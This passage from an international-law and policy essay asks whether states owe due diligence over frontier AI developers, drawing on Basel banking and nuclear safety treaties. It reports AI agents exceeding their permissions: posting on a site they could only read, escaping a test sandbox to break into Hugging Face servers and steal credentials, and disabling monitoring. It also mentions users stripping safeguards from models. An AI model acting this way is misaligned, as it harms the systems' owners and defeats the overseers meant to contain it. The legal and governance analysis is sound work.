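The harm must also be significant. In May 2026 thousands of OpenAI agents posted about 18,000 messages on a German website that programmers edit together, although they had permission only to read it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). The European Commission looked into the matter. A German claim against the United States over the incident would probably fail, because the International Law Commission's articles require a real detrimental effect on something like health, industry or property.

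### Whether due diligence binds states online

For digital damage, B would do better to rely on the *Corfu Channel* duty, under which a state must not knowingly let its territory be used against the rights of other states. But governments disagree about whether that duty binds them in cyberspace. The table draws on official statements in *Due diligence*, a page from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber-defence centre in Estonia.

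| Government | Is the duty binding online? | What the government adds |
|---|---|---|
| France (2019) | Yes | An injured state may respond with countermeasures |
| Netherlands (2019) | Yes | The harm must be serious but need not be physical |
| Germany (2021) | Yes | The duty matters more online because systems are so interconnected |
| Japan (2021) | Yes | A credible warning from another state can oblige a government to act |
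| Norway (2021) | Yes | The duty applies to hazardous activities of any kind |
| African Union (2024) | Yes | What a state must do depends on its means |
| Israel (2020) | No | Cyberspace is mostly private and decentralised |
| New Zealand (2020) | Not convinced | If the duty exists, only actual knowledge should count |
| United Kingdom (2021) | Not yet | States have not practised it enough to make it law |
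| United States (2021) | Not convinced | A state that receives notice of harmful activity must still take reasonable steps |
| Canada (2022) | Undecided | It expects states to act once they know |
| China (2021) | Unclear | No state "shall" knowingly allow such use of its territory |

*Drawing the Cyber Baseline* adds Argentina to the governments that reject a binding duty and notes that most states had not yet said how they think international law applies in cyberspace.

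Customary law forms when states generally follow a practice because they regard it as legally required. Many governments support the duty, and their number is growing, but the United States, home to most frontier developers, is not among them. A state that consistently objects to a rule while it is forming is usually not bound by it, so a European government could not simply hold the United States to the European view.

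Israel's government doubts that the due-diligence duty carries over to cyberspace. It argues that the duty developed in environmental law, where a state typically controls or at least oversees the source of the harm, such as a polluting power plant, whereas nobody oversees most of what happens in cyberspace. This argument is persuasive for individual hackers, but a frontier developer is much more like the power plant. There are only a handful of such companies, and their governments know where they are, who manages them and roughly how much electricity they use. A government could therefore accept Israel's argument about hackers and still owe a duty over its AI developers.

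Coco and de Souza Dias, in *'Cyber Due Diligence'*, criticise an "all-or-nothing" discourse in which either states have agreed on a special rule for cyberspace or they have no duty of care there at all. They describe existing law as a patchwork of protective obligations. This approach is more promising for AI, because B would not need to show that states had ever agreed on a rule about models, only that an existing duty covered the particular harm.

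### What a home state should have known

Under the International Law Commission's objective test, an activity carries a risk if a properly informed observer would have recognised it at the time, even if the people running the activity did not. A state also has a continuing duty to find out which activities on its territory are dangerous. An activity that looked safe when it began may come under the Commission's articles when scientists discover a weakness in it.

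Just Security points out that states usually answer only for foreseeable harm, and an AI agent may do something nobody predicted. This is less of an obstacle to holding states responsible than it seems. A chemicals regulator has to know that valves can fail, but does not have to predict which one will. Similarly, a government could have known that agents might escape and attack someone, even though nobody could have said in advance which company an escaped agent would attack.

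By the end of 2026 a home state could hardly claim not to know that its companies' AI agents could act dangerously. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the July break-in a "warning shot" and said that capable agents could now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that Anthropic and Meta also said their models had hacked real systems during testing. In the autumn, OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to disable monitoring, and its researchers reported that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive has also asked for legislation.

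A government can have a duty to investigate a warning without believing it. Officials may suspect that companies exaggerate the power of their products, but a company's admission of a break-in deserves more weight than a speech, because the company gains little from an admission that brings it lawsuits.

B would have to show that the home state should have known about the kind of harm B suffered, not just about a different risk. The incidents show that models can break into computer systems without orders, but they do not show that a model will cause a catastrophe.

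New Zealand's suggestion that only actual knowledge should count would make this premise much harder to prove. It would also reward a home state for not inspecting its developers, because knowing less about them would reduce what it owed other states.

### Who decides what is reasonable

A home state should not be able to meet its due-diligence duty just by relying on its developer's safety framework. If it could, the company would decide what its government owed to other countries, and could lower the standard by publishing a new version. The framework is more useful to a state bringing a claim. If a developer has promised to keep certain filters running and its model weights secure, its government cannot easily argue that nobody could have done so, or that an inspector would not have known what to check.

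National law is a poor standard too. In the *Alabama* arbitration, Britain defined due diligence as the care that governments ordinarily take in their own domestic affairs. The United States wanted diligence "proportioned to the magnitude of the subject" and to the strength of the state that owed it. According to the Commission's commentary, the arbitrators preferred the American definition. That definition would now count against the United States, because frontier AI is a large subject and no state has more power over it.

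A standard written by a coalition of states would be better. The Commission expects a state to put "accepted international standards" into its law, and judges the state's conduct against them. A standard's weight therefore depends heavily on whether states have accepted it. If ten host states published a standard that the United States had rejected, a court could treat it as evidence of what careful governments do, but not as binding. The evidence would be stronger if American developers already met the standard in order to sell in Europe, because that would show it was practical.

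None of these standards resolves the disagreement over how likely a disaster is. The prevention articles cover even unlikely disasters, and the Commission says appropriate measures may include acting "by way of abundant caution" before the science is certain. Suppose experts agree that an accident with some future model could kill a million people abroad, but pessimists put the chance at one in 100 each year and optimists at one in 100,000. The average toll would be 10,000 deaths a year on the pessimists' estimate and ten on the optimists'.

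Even ten deaths a year would justify making the developer report incidents and admit inspectors, since neither is much of a burden. Stopping the model would be easy to justify on the pessimists' figure but hard on the optimists'. Precaution therefore requires a government to do something while the experts still disagree, but it does not settle how far the government must go. A court would probably find a breach if a home state had not required reporting and inspections, but would be reluctant to find one because the state had not stopped the model.

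Some cheap measures involve cloud companies, which rent out the computers that AI models run on. *From Compute to Coercion* proposes that states exercise due diligence partly by regulating these companies, because the companies can identify customers, keep records, watch for certain uses and cut off access. The state would still owe the duty, and what it demanded of a company would depend on how serious and likely the harm was and how much control the company had. State C, which has the data centre but nobody who can evaluate a model, could at least require the centre's owner to identify the customer and report defined high-risk activity. A developer that owns its data centres would escape this check unless the state applied the same rules to it.

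### The right to life

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) offer a different argument for a duty to regulate AI, based on the precautionary principle and the right to life. The precautionary principle holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone action against serious or irreversible harm. They argue that it has become a general principle of international law and applies to any threat to humanity's existence. The right to life obliges states both to refrain from killing people and to protect them from threats. Together, they argue, these principles require states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction, even though scientists disagree about how large the risk is.

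This route avoids the arguments about physical consequences and cyberspace. But Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the exact content of the precautionary principle. In 2011, the judges who answered Nauru's question about the seabed saw only a trend towards making precaution part of customary law.

The other difficulty is whether a state's duty to protect the right to life extends to people abroad. The main treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, protects people within a state's territory and subject to its jurisdiction. The UN committee that monitors the Covenant said in 2018 that states should also regulate companies on their territory whose activities foreseeably threaten lives elsewhere. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights took a similar view in 2017. The European Court of Human Rights has been more cautious. In 2024 it refused to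 hear six young Portuguese people's climate complaint against 32 countries other than Portugal, because the six were not within those countries' jurisdiction. The United States has long maintained that the Covenant does not apply outside its territory, and China has signed it but never ratified it.

This difficulty largely disappears for human extinction. A model that killed everyone would kill the home state's residents too. The state undoubtedly has to protect their right to life, and doing so would protect everyone else. The argument is much weaker for the hospitals in B, where every victim is a foreigner. It therefore works best for extinction, the risk whose probability is most disputed, and is least useful for the more ordinary accidents that are more likely to lead to a claim.

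The United States has accepted a procedure under the Covenant that lets another member file a complaint against it with the UN committee. The procedure can end only in a report or a friendly settlement, and no state used it in its first forty years.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The company had reduced the usual safeguards for the test and meant to keep the models off the internet, but they got online. Between July 10 and 13, AI agents searching for answers to the test broke into Hugging Face. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release was mainly responsible.

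Axios reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took passwords and other credentials, and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on July 16. OpenAI's security staff noticed suspicious activity on July 19, connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and disclosed the company's role on July 21.

There had been earlier signs. In late May an OpenAI team saw an agent reach the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. OpenAI later conceded that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

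Several American authorities then acted against OpenAI. A coalition of state attorneys general demanded information from the company, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office), and Alabama issued a subpoena. On November 16 California sued, calling OpenAI's practices a public nuisance and asking a judge to order the company to change them and give up any profits from them. OpenAI said that every major lab faces the same problem and that it had since strengthened its safeguards.

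### The claim if the servers had been abroad

Hugging Face is based in New York. Suppose it had been based in state B, with all its servers there, and B's government brought a claim against the United States.

B would have no trouble with jurisdiction but would struggle to show the right kind of harm. Nobody was hurt and no machine was destroyed, so B could not easily use the prevention articles. It would have to rely on *Corfu Channel* and name a right of its own that the intrusion violated. The obvious one is sovereignty over computers on its territory, although governments disagree about when a hack violates sovereignty, and Britain denies that there is a separate rule against such violations. Most governments that accept due diligence online also require serious adverse consequences. B could point out that thousands of companies download models from Hugging Face and that the intruders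 could have tampered with them. But they apparently did not, so B could show only a risk of serious consequences, and its claim would probably fail for that reason. If the agents had shut down a hospital, B's case would be far stronger.

To prove knowledge, B would start with the American restrictions on Anthropic's cybersecurity model in June. They show that the government already knew frontier models could carry out dangerous hacks, and it could have asked how developers contained them during tests. OpenAI's knowledge of the trouble in May would not count as the government's. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that California's attorney general called the attack "entirely foreseeable", which B could also quote. The attorney general was blaming OpenAI, not the United States, but a competent regulator might also have foreseen what OpenAI could foresee.

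Reasonable measures were available. Congress could have required developers to tell a regulator whenever a model got out of a test environment, and to suspend the test until they understood why. Nuclear operators face stricter rules. The federal government had no such requirement, and its voluntary reviews were for models that companies planned to release, which did not include this model.

The United States would answer that California already required summaries of the risks from internal models. This is a proper defence, because international law treats California's conduct as that of the United States, but it is a weak one, because a periodic summary would not have stopped a test that was going wrong in June. The lawsuits and subpoenas came too late to prevent anything, though they would help the United States show that it was no longer neglecting its duty.

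Causation would be harder to prove than the breach. B would argue that a report in late May would have given a regulator six weeks to intervene. But OpenAI's security team opened an investigation on July 5, removed the access it knew about and let the tests resume, because the people in charge had not grasped what the agents were doing. B would have to show that a government inspector would have understood the danger better. An inspector might have, especially if a rule had required the tests to stop, but a court that demanded as much certainty as the ICJ did in *Bosnia v Serbia* would probably award no compensation.

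B would also depend on its opponent's company for evidence. OpenAI published a long technical report on August 26, and METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit, published an independent one the same day. Even so, the company had not disclosed everything, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), and California alleges that the full extent of the problem is still unknown. Reporting duties do not always help. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* says that the company filed no formal report with the EU about another security incident, under a law that does not make clear how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

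The law gives B some help with proof. A court can draw inferences, as the court in *Corfu Channel* did about the minefield, and the Commission's commentary places the burden of proving that the home state met its duty more on that state than on the one complaining. But that burden concerns the home state's care, not the cause of the damage. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran 2026) explains that victims are short of evidence in ordinary lawsuits too because AI systems are opaque, and reports proposals to presume that a system was defective unless its developer proves otherwise. States could agree on a similar presumption, under which a home state that had never inspected the developer would have to prove that an inspection would have made no difference.

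However, a court would be unlikely to hear the case. The United States does not accept the ICJ's general jurisdiction, and the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, to which it belongs, sends disputes to the Court only if both sides agree. The United States might also insist that the company sue OpenAI in American courts first. B could still negotiate. After a fire at a Sandoz chemical warehouse near Basel poisoned the Rhine in 1986, Switzerland acknowledged to Germany, without a court order, that it had not regulated its industry with due diligence. But the two countries were close neighbours that shared the river, and the United States would be under less pressure to make such an admission to B.

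B might get further by acting against the company. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies and has asked whether the summer's incidents affected any organisations in the EU. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. But legal experts doubt that the EU's law covers these incidents, because the law exempts research and the incidents happened during testing.

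### A foreign user and a stolen afternoon

Suppose instead that a criminal in state E pays for an American model, gets around its safeguards and uses it one afternoon to break into the same servers in B.

E has jurisdiction over the criminal and the United States over the developer, so both could owe B a duty. The criminal's decision makes the prevention articles harder to use against the United States, and one customer among millions is not someone the government should have known about. B would have to argue that the system of oversight was inadequate because the government didn't make the developer watch for misuse, close accounts and keep records. If the government did, it has probably met its duty even though one criminal got through.

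The claim becomes much stronger if B sends a warning. Suppose B gives American officials the account details on Monday, they do nothing, and the attacks continue for two weeks. The officials now have actual knowledge, which would be enough even on New Zealand's view, and the remedy is simply to close an account. The United States accepts that a state in this position "must take reasonable steps", though it does not say whether it considers this a legal duty. Causation is also easier to prove for attacks after the warning, unless the criminal could have switched to an equally good model.

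### A model that someone else has changed

In the last version, a developer in state A publishes a model's weights. Someone in state D downloads them, removes the safeguards and gives the modified model to the criminal in E, who runs it on a computer there and attacks B.

The attack does not come from A's territory, so *Corfu Channel* points to E, and perhaps to D. Once the model was published, A could not have stopped the attack, even if B had warned it. A's only part was to let the developer publish, so B would have to argue that A should have required an assessment first, that the assessment would have shown the danger, and that A should then have forbidden the release. The law on this is unsettled. Tran gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American open model. If the chatbot gives harmful advice, the company that deployed it is the natural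 defendant, and it is uncertain what the American developer owes.

Causation would be the main problem. Two strangers made their own decisions after the release, and the criminal would have used an equally capable model from another country if one was available. A's best defence would therefore improve with every other state that was equally careless, and states could close that gap only by agreeing on a common rule for releases. Foreseeability would be less of a problem, because people in the field know that users can strip safeguards from downloaded weights, and OpenAI warned in August that open models would soon match the abilities its agents had shown in July.

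The duty of due diligence covers frontier AI, but unevenly. A home state that ignores a known risk of physical harm from a developer's own systems is probably in breach today, whether or not anyone can take it to court. The duty is uncertain for digital damage, depends heavily on warnings in cases of misuse, and offers very little protection against models that anyone can download. Other governments can still use it now. Whenever a developer reports an incident, they can write to its home state to describe the danger and ask what the regulator has done, so that the state can no longer say it did not know.

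## Why governments accepted these rules, and whether AI offers the same reasons

Due diligence can bind a state that never signed an agreement, but the Concordat and the Convention on Nuclear Safety exist only because governments wanted them or something that came with them. Governments would need similar reasons to accept an AI version.

### Three failed banks and a dozen countries

Herstatt was one of several banks that failed in 1974. *The Basel Committee and Global Governance* (Alexander, 2003) describes two others. British authorities closed an Israeli-owned bank in London because it was insolvent, and Franklin National Bank in the United States failed after speculating heavily in foreign exchange. The Federal Reserve guaranteed Franklin's short-term currency commitments to stop the crisis from spreading. Banks had failed in three major financial countries within months, so none of those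 countries could treat weak supervision as a foreign problem.

Few people had to agree on what to do, because the Basel Committee consisted of supervisors and central bankers from a dozen countries. It had no founding treaty, decided by consensus and kept its discussions secret. Alexander writes that it relied on personal contacts and insisted that its agreements were not binding, so no parliament had to ratify them. Most member countries were also home to some international banks and host to others, so a German supervisor who promised to watch German banks abroad got the same promise about American banks in Frankfurt. The Committee finished the first Concordat in less than a year.

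### Shared interest or pressure?

Common interest explains the Concordat fairly well, because dividing up supervision placed little burden on the banks. It explains the Committee's most famous agreement, the Capital Accord of 1988, less well. The Accord required international banks to hold capital of at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets. Banks with less had to raise more capital or lend less, so some countries stood to lose.

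The Accord began with American law. After Latin American countries struggled to repay their debts, Congress passed a law in 1983 that imposed capital standards on American banks. The banks objected that foreign competitors, especially Japanese ones, could operate with less capital. In 1987 the United States and Britain agreed on a joint standard and took it to the Committee, where it became the basis of the Accord. Other members knew that their banks needed access to New York and London, and that the two governments might apply the standard to foreign banks there even if the Committee did not adopt it.

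The political scientists Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors argue that the Accord mainly shifted costs. They say American politicians wanted to look tough on banks without putting them at a disadvantage, so they made foreign banks bear part of the burden. But Japan won a valuable concession, since its banks could count 45% of their unrealised gains on shares towards the requirement. The fear of another crisis probably led the members to negotiate, and American and British market power explains why the final agreement was close to the American and British draft.

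After BCCI, Congress again acted first. It passed its test for foreign banks in December 1991, and the Committee issued its minimum standards seven months later. Both times, the United States promoted an international rule after legislating at home. This matters for AI because Congress has not yet passed a law that binds frontier developers.

### Rules for countries outside the club

Many countries with no seat on the Committee adopted the 1988 Accord, including South Korea, Mexico and Australia. They had little choice if they wanted foreign lenders to trust their banks. Alexander objects that the Committee was writing rules for the world without being accountable to most of it. Critics of the Accord's planned successor, Basel II, said it was too complex and would make banks cut lending in a downturn, and Alexander thinks regulators from more countries would have produced better standards.

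The complaint about accountability is stronger than the one about quality, since a larger committee might have worked more slowly and still made the same mistakes. The Committee did admit China, India, Brazil and others in 2009, after a financial crisis that began in the countries that had written the rules. It now has members from 28 jurisdictions.

An AI club would face the same criticism from the start. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher 2026), a policy paper for the ICT4Peace Foundation, cites a UN finding that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, take part in none of the major international AI initiatives. A group of home states could reasonably meet without these countries to divide up supervision, but the countries should have a say in how much risk their hospitals have to accept.

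### How the nuclear convention got its members

Governments agreed within months of Chernobyl to warn and help one another after an accident, but they took longer to accept a treaty about safety inside their own plants. A conference in Vienna called for such a treaty in September 1991, when the Soviet Union was breaking up and several countries were running Soviet-designed reactors they could not afford to repair. Government experts met seven times between May 1992 and February 1994, and a diplomatic conference adopted the text in June 1994.

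Some governments wanted detailed technical standards in the treaty, but regulators worked in very different ways. American regulators told operators what to do, for example, while British regulators set goals and made operators show how they would meet them. Technical standards could also go out of date before parliaments ratified a revision. And strict standards would have put some eastern European states in breach on the day they joined, so the states with the most worrying reactors might have stayed out. The negotiators settled on principles that most western countries already followed.

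The light burden of joining partly explains the convention's wide membership, but states also had something to gain. Countries downwind of old reactors wanted a right to ask about them. The owners of those reactors wanted western money and expertise, which the G7 countries began organising in 1992. Operators everywhere had reason to fear another accident abroad, because Chernobyl had turned voters against nuclear power even in countries whose own plants were undamaged. Italians voted against it in a 1987 referendum, and Italy closed its last reactors.

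Under Article 31, the convention could enter into force only after 22 states had ratified it, including 17 with at least one reactor that had started up. States without reactors therefore could not set up a review on their own, with no states with reactors to question. About thirty countries had reactors, so no single state could block the convention by refusing to ratify it. It took effect in October 1996 with France, Japan, Russia and China among its members. The United States, which had the most reactors, had signed in 1994 but did not ratify until 1999.

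### How AI compares

The table compares the political conditions behind the two regimes with those for AI.

| | Banking | Nuclear safety | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Home states** | A dozen on the Committee | About thirty with reactors | Fewer than ten, and one has most of the developers |
| **Who could harm whom** | Most members were both home and host | Fallout could cross borders, and one accident hurt the industry everywhere | Anyone could suffer harm, but most states are only hosts |
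| **Measuring the risk** | A crude ratio that everyone could calculate | Radiation readings and long operating experience | Computing power shows which models are large, not which are dangerous |
| **Military rivalry** | Little connection | The treaty left out military reactors | Armies and companies can use the same models |
| **Time needed** | Under a year for the Concordat | Five years from the first call to entry into force | New models appear every few months |
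| **The United States** | Pushed for common rules | Helped write the treaty and joined late | Rejects global governance |

AI developers have few home states, which should make negotiations easier, but those states are very unequal. If the United States agreed to answer questions about its developers, dozens of governments would have questions for it, and it would have few to ask in return. China is the exception, because each country has powerful models that could harm the other, so each would learn something it wanted to know from exchanging answers.

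American developers also have a reason to care about carelessness abroad. A disaster caused by a Chinese model could turn American voters against AI, much as the Chernobyl accident turned Italians against nuclear power. Harm can also fall on the developer's own country, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. That gives Washington a good reason to regulate, but not necessarily to report to anyone else.

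Governments are closer to agreeing on which models to examine than on how dangerous those models are. A discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June would set a computing threshold comparable to the South Korean and Chinese ones, according to GCSP. The 8% rule for banks did more than such a threshold would, because it limited how much risk a bank could take with its capital. It was also a rough compromise, and some banks that met it still failed. Governments might accept a similarly rough limit for AI after a serious accident, when they would fear a bad rule less than having none at all.

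Delay is a greater problem for a treaty than for guidance. A small group could agree on who supervises which AI developer as quickly as the Basel Committee agreed on who supervises which bank in 1975. Agreement takes much longer when supervisors negotiate numbers that affect profits. The revision of the Capital Accord, for example, took from 1999 to 2004.

### What Washington and Beijing want

The American position on global institutions hardly changed during 2026. In February Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, told a summit in New Delhi that "we totally reject global governance of AI" (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). On September 22 Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). The administration also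 wants to stop others from building such institutions. A White House official said it would press G20 countries not to set up new AI oversight bodies (Stan, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, 2026).

The administration does work with other governments when it sees an advantage. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, saw "potential benefits" in coordinating with allies on certain security threats. That same month Helberg presented a declaration on AI at a Washington summit of market economies, and said that governments should approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" (IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026)). The coalition that met there focuses on growth and supply chains, not on supervising developers.

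Three days after Trump's UN speech, the White House announced a regular dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Chinese government confirmed both in almost the same words (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the leaders' summit produced no major breakthroughs. Still, the incident channel is a modest version of the early warning that nuclear states must give one another.

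Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions no military agreement and reports only that Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control. Even if the leaders did agree, the two governments have not published a common text that others could hold them to.

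China is friendlier to international institutions. It does not oppose oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). In July representatives of 29 countries, including China, Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Its founding agreement aims to make AI beneficial, safe and fair, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). China risks little by making such statements while the United States refuses to join anything. None commits Beijing to let other governments examine how it supervises its developers, which would be a better test of its intentions.

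Military competition makes both governments cautious. The United States told the UN in its *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025) that it was integrating AI into its armed forces. Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A government that thinks this way may accept narrow promises about how armies use AI, but it will not readily describe its best models to a rival.

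### When a founder loses interest

American support for the Basel standards has weakened too. *Basel consensus, reforms under pressure by US banks* (Davies, 2025), by a former head of Britain's financial regulator, reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice-chair for supervision, planned to cut supervisory staff by 30%, scale back enforcement and exempt many community banks from the Basel framework. Stephen Miran, another Federal Reserve governor, questioned the extra capital required of the world's most important banks. Meanwhile, the Basel Committee's members, including the Americans, had endorsed a statement calling for the latest rules to be implemented "in full and consistently".

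Not all of this breaks the agreement, since the Accord was meant for international banks and the United States had chosen to apply it to small domestic ones as well. Davies also thought it was too early to say whether American rules would become incompatible with Basel. But cuts in staff and enforcement can weaken supervision without changing any written rule, and a foreign regulator may notice only when a bank fails.

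Other countries do have a way to respond. Klaas Knot, then head of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, warned American banks that if the Basel rules unravelled, other countries might stop treating American regulation as equivalent to their own. The banks would then lose easy access to foreign markets. This threat is credible because they earn a lot abroad and foreign regulators already license them. An AI agreement would need a similar penalty in place before American support faded, because host states would struggle to create one afterwards.

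### Certifying countries

Some proposals for AI borrow directly from these regimes. In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues suggested an international AI organisation that would certify countries instead of companies, checking whether each country's regulation met minimum standards (*International Governance of Civilian AI*). Members would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could stop exporting specialised chips to them. Developers in an uncertified country would lose business, so they would press their government to regulate them properly.

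The trade penalty gives the scheme its force and is also its greatest weakness. So many products now involve AI in their supply chains that a complete ban would disrupt much of world trade, and customs officers could not tell which goods it covered. Few countries would impose it on the United States. The Basel Committee refused to certify whole jurisdictions even in banking, where the standards were much clearer.

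No government has set up such an organisation, and the trade restrictions imposed so far are not tied to certificates. On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department further limited China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers can rent in overseas data centres. China cannot get these restrictions lifted by supervising its developers better, so they give it no reason to improve its supervision. US leverage may also be shrinking. Bessent said that China had ordered few of the chips it was still allowed to buy because it was trying to make its own.

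### A narrow binding core

Stauffacher proposes binding rules only for loss of control over the most advanced systems and for their misuse in biological, cyber or military attacks. The rules would cover models that were trained with at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations and also showed capabilities well beyond those of earlier models. A scientific panel at the UN would review the threshold. Countries would cooperate voluntarily on testing methods and incident reports, and would decide everything else for themselves. The same duties would apply to American and Chinese models of equal capability, which Stauffacher thinks would make the rules acceptable to rivals.

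The model is how regulators treated the largest banks after 2008. They identified the banks whose failure could endanger the whole financial system, required them to hold extra capital and supervised them more closely. Stauffacher writes that the world agreed on common standards only for these banks, but the Basel III rules of the same period covered international banks generally. The standards for the largest banks are a good precedent for concentrating on a few dangerous companies, but because they were not a treaty, they give little reason to expect states to accept binding law.

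In return for accepting the rules, poorer countries would get access to the technology, including shared computing centres and open models. Stauffacher compares this to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which promised peaceful nuclear technology to states that gave up nuclear weapons, and concedes that many of those states think the promise was poorly kept. The bargain gives host states a reason to join but gives the United States little. It could also undermine the core rules, because a model anyone can download is hard to control if it turns out to be dangerous. The partners would have to limit open release to models below the threshold, or first show that a more capable model was safe.

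### Buffers and an early warning system

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) borrows from the rules meant to catch risks building up across many banks at once. Developers and outside testers would report dangerous capabilities, thefts and signs of lost control to a government clearing house, which would pass each report to a group of specialists with a plan already prepared. Because the clearing house would receive reports from every company, it could notice, for example, that the same trick had defeated two developers' safeguards in one week. The scheme also covers models that developers use internally, which most regulation misses.

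Riskier models would also need stronger safeguards, much as riskier loans require more capital. Mehta estimates how much damage a model could do by multiplying three numbers:

effective compute at risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the highest level in the industry. Suppose a model took 10²⁷ operations to train, has half the maximum autonomy and reaches a tenth as many users and systems as the most widely deployed model. Its score is the product of the three, 5 × 10²⁵. A high score would trigger measures such as outside audits or tighter limits on the tools the model can use.

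A separate measure counts the hours that experts have spent attacking the model, adjusted for their independence and access. A thousand hours of attacks by fully independent testers would count as 1,000 if the testers had full access to the model's weights, but as 200 if they could use the model only as ordinary customers do. A third score measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

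These numbers would help a home authority compare models, which is hard to do with an inventory alone. But OpenAI had meant to keep the test models involved in the July break-in off the internet, so their estimated reach would have been close to zero just before they got out. Mehta anticipates this problem and sets a minimum reach for capable models, but then the choice of minimum largely determines the score.

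Mehta also acknowledges the main objection, that ratios and buffers could give false assurance by making AI supervision look as rigorous as bank supervision. Auditors cannot check a model's capability the way they check a bank's accounts, and no central bank could step in after a disaster. Companies would try to game the scores, as banks have gamed their risk weights. Mehta proposes testing the measures in exercises before anyone relies on them. That is reasonable, but governments can start the clearing house before the results are in, because it would be useful even if the scores proved worthless. In the United States it would begin as a voluntary pilot, since no agency has the power to demand the reports.

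A looser way to follow Basel's example is to start with voluntary technical standards for AI companies. The Basel Committee spent years building relationships before it agreed on capital requirements, and people who work on early standards can gain the experience to write binding ones later. But banks complied partly because lenders and foreign regulators expected it, and criminals who misuse models face no such pressure. Standards that depend on slow consensus are also unlikely to restrain an industry that changes quickly.

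### A coalition without the main home states

Suppose the European Union, Britain, Canada, South Korea and a group of host states formed a coalition that required each member to prove it supervised its frontier developers. Most members would pass easily because they have no frontier developers to supervise. The United States and China would be unaffected, since a membership condition puts no pressure on a country that does not want to join.

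The members would also have to agree on which models the rules covered. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that these governments regulate similar subjects in very different ways. Of the 17 jurisdictions that define the models they cover, only the European Union and South Korea set a numerical threshold for a property of the model itself. Most of the others rely on a written description, which could lead two regulators to opposite conclusions about the same model.

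The coalition could use the same threat that Knot made to the American banks. If a developer's home state had shown that it supervised the company properly, the coalition could accept the developer for sensitive uses, such as hospitals' critical systems, without further checks. Other developers would have to undergo the coalition's own inspection or stay out of those uses. Good supervision at home would then save a company time and money in every member country, and American developers might ask Washington for it.

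Besides a large market such as the EU's, the coalition would need a sensible rule for when the agreement takes effect. If the United States had to join first, it could block the agreement by staying out. If any twenty countries could bring the agreement into force, it might begin with no developers to supervise. The coalition could follow the nuclear example and require several developers' home states to join, such as France, Canada, South Korea and Britain, without specifying which ones. It would then have some real supervision to review, though not of most frontier models.

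The political conditions for a worldwide agreement are poor in December 2026. The United States and China share enough fears to set up a channel for incidents, but neither has agreed to answer for how it supervises its companies. The history of banking suggests that this could change if Congress bound American developers by law, because they would then want their foreign rivals to face the same rules. A coalition should therefore write its standard now and keep it close to what the bills in Congress would require, so that the United States could meet it without creating a second system.
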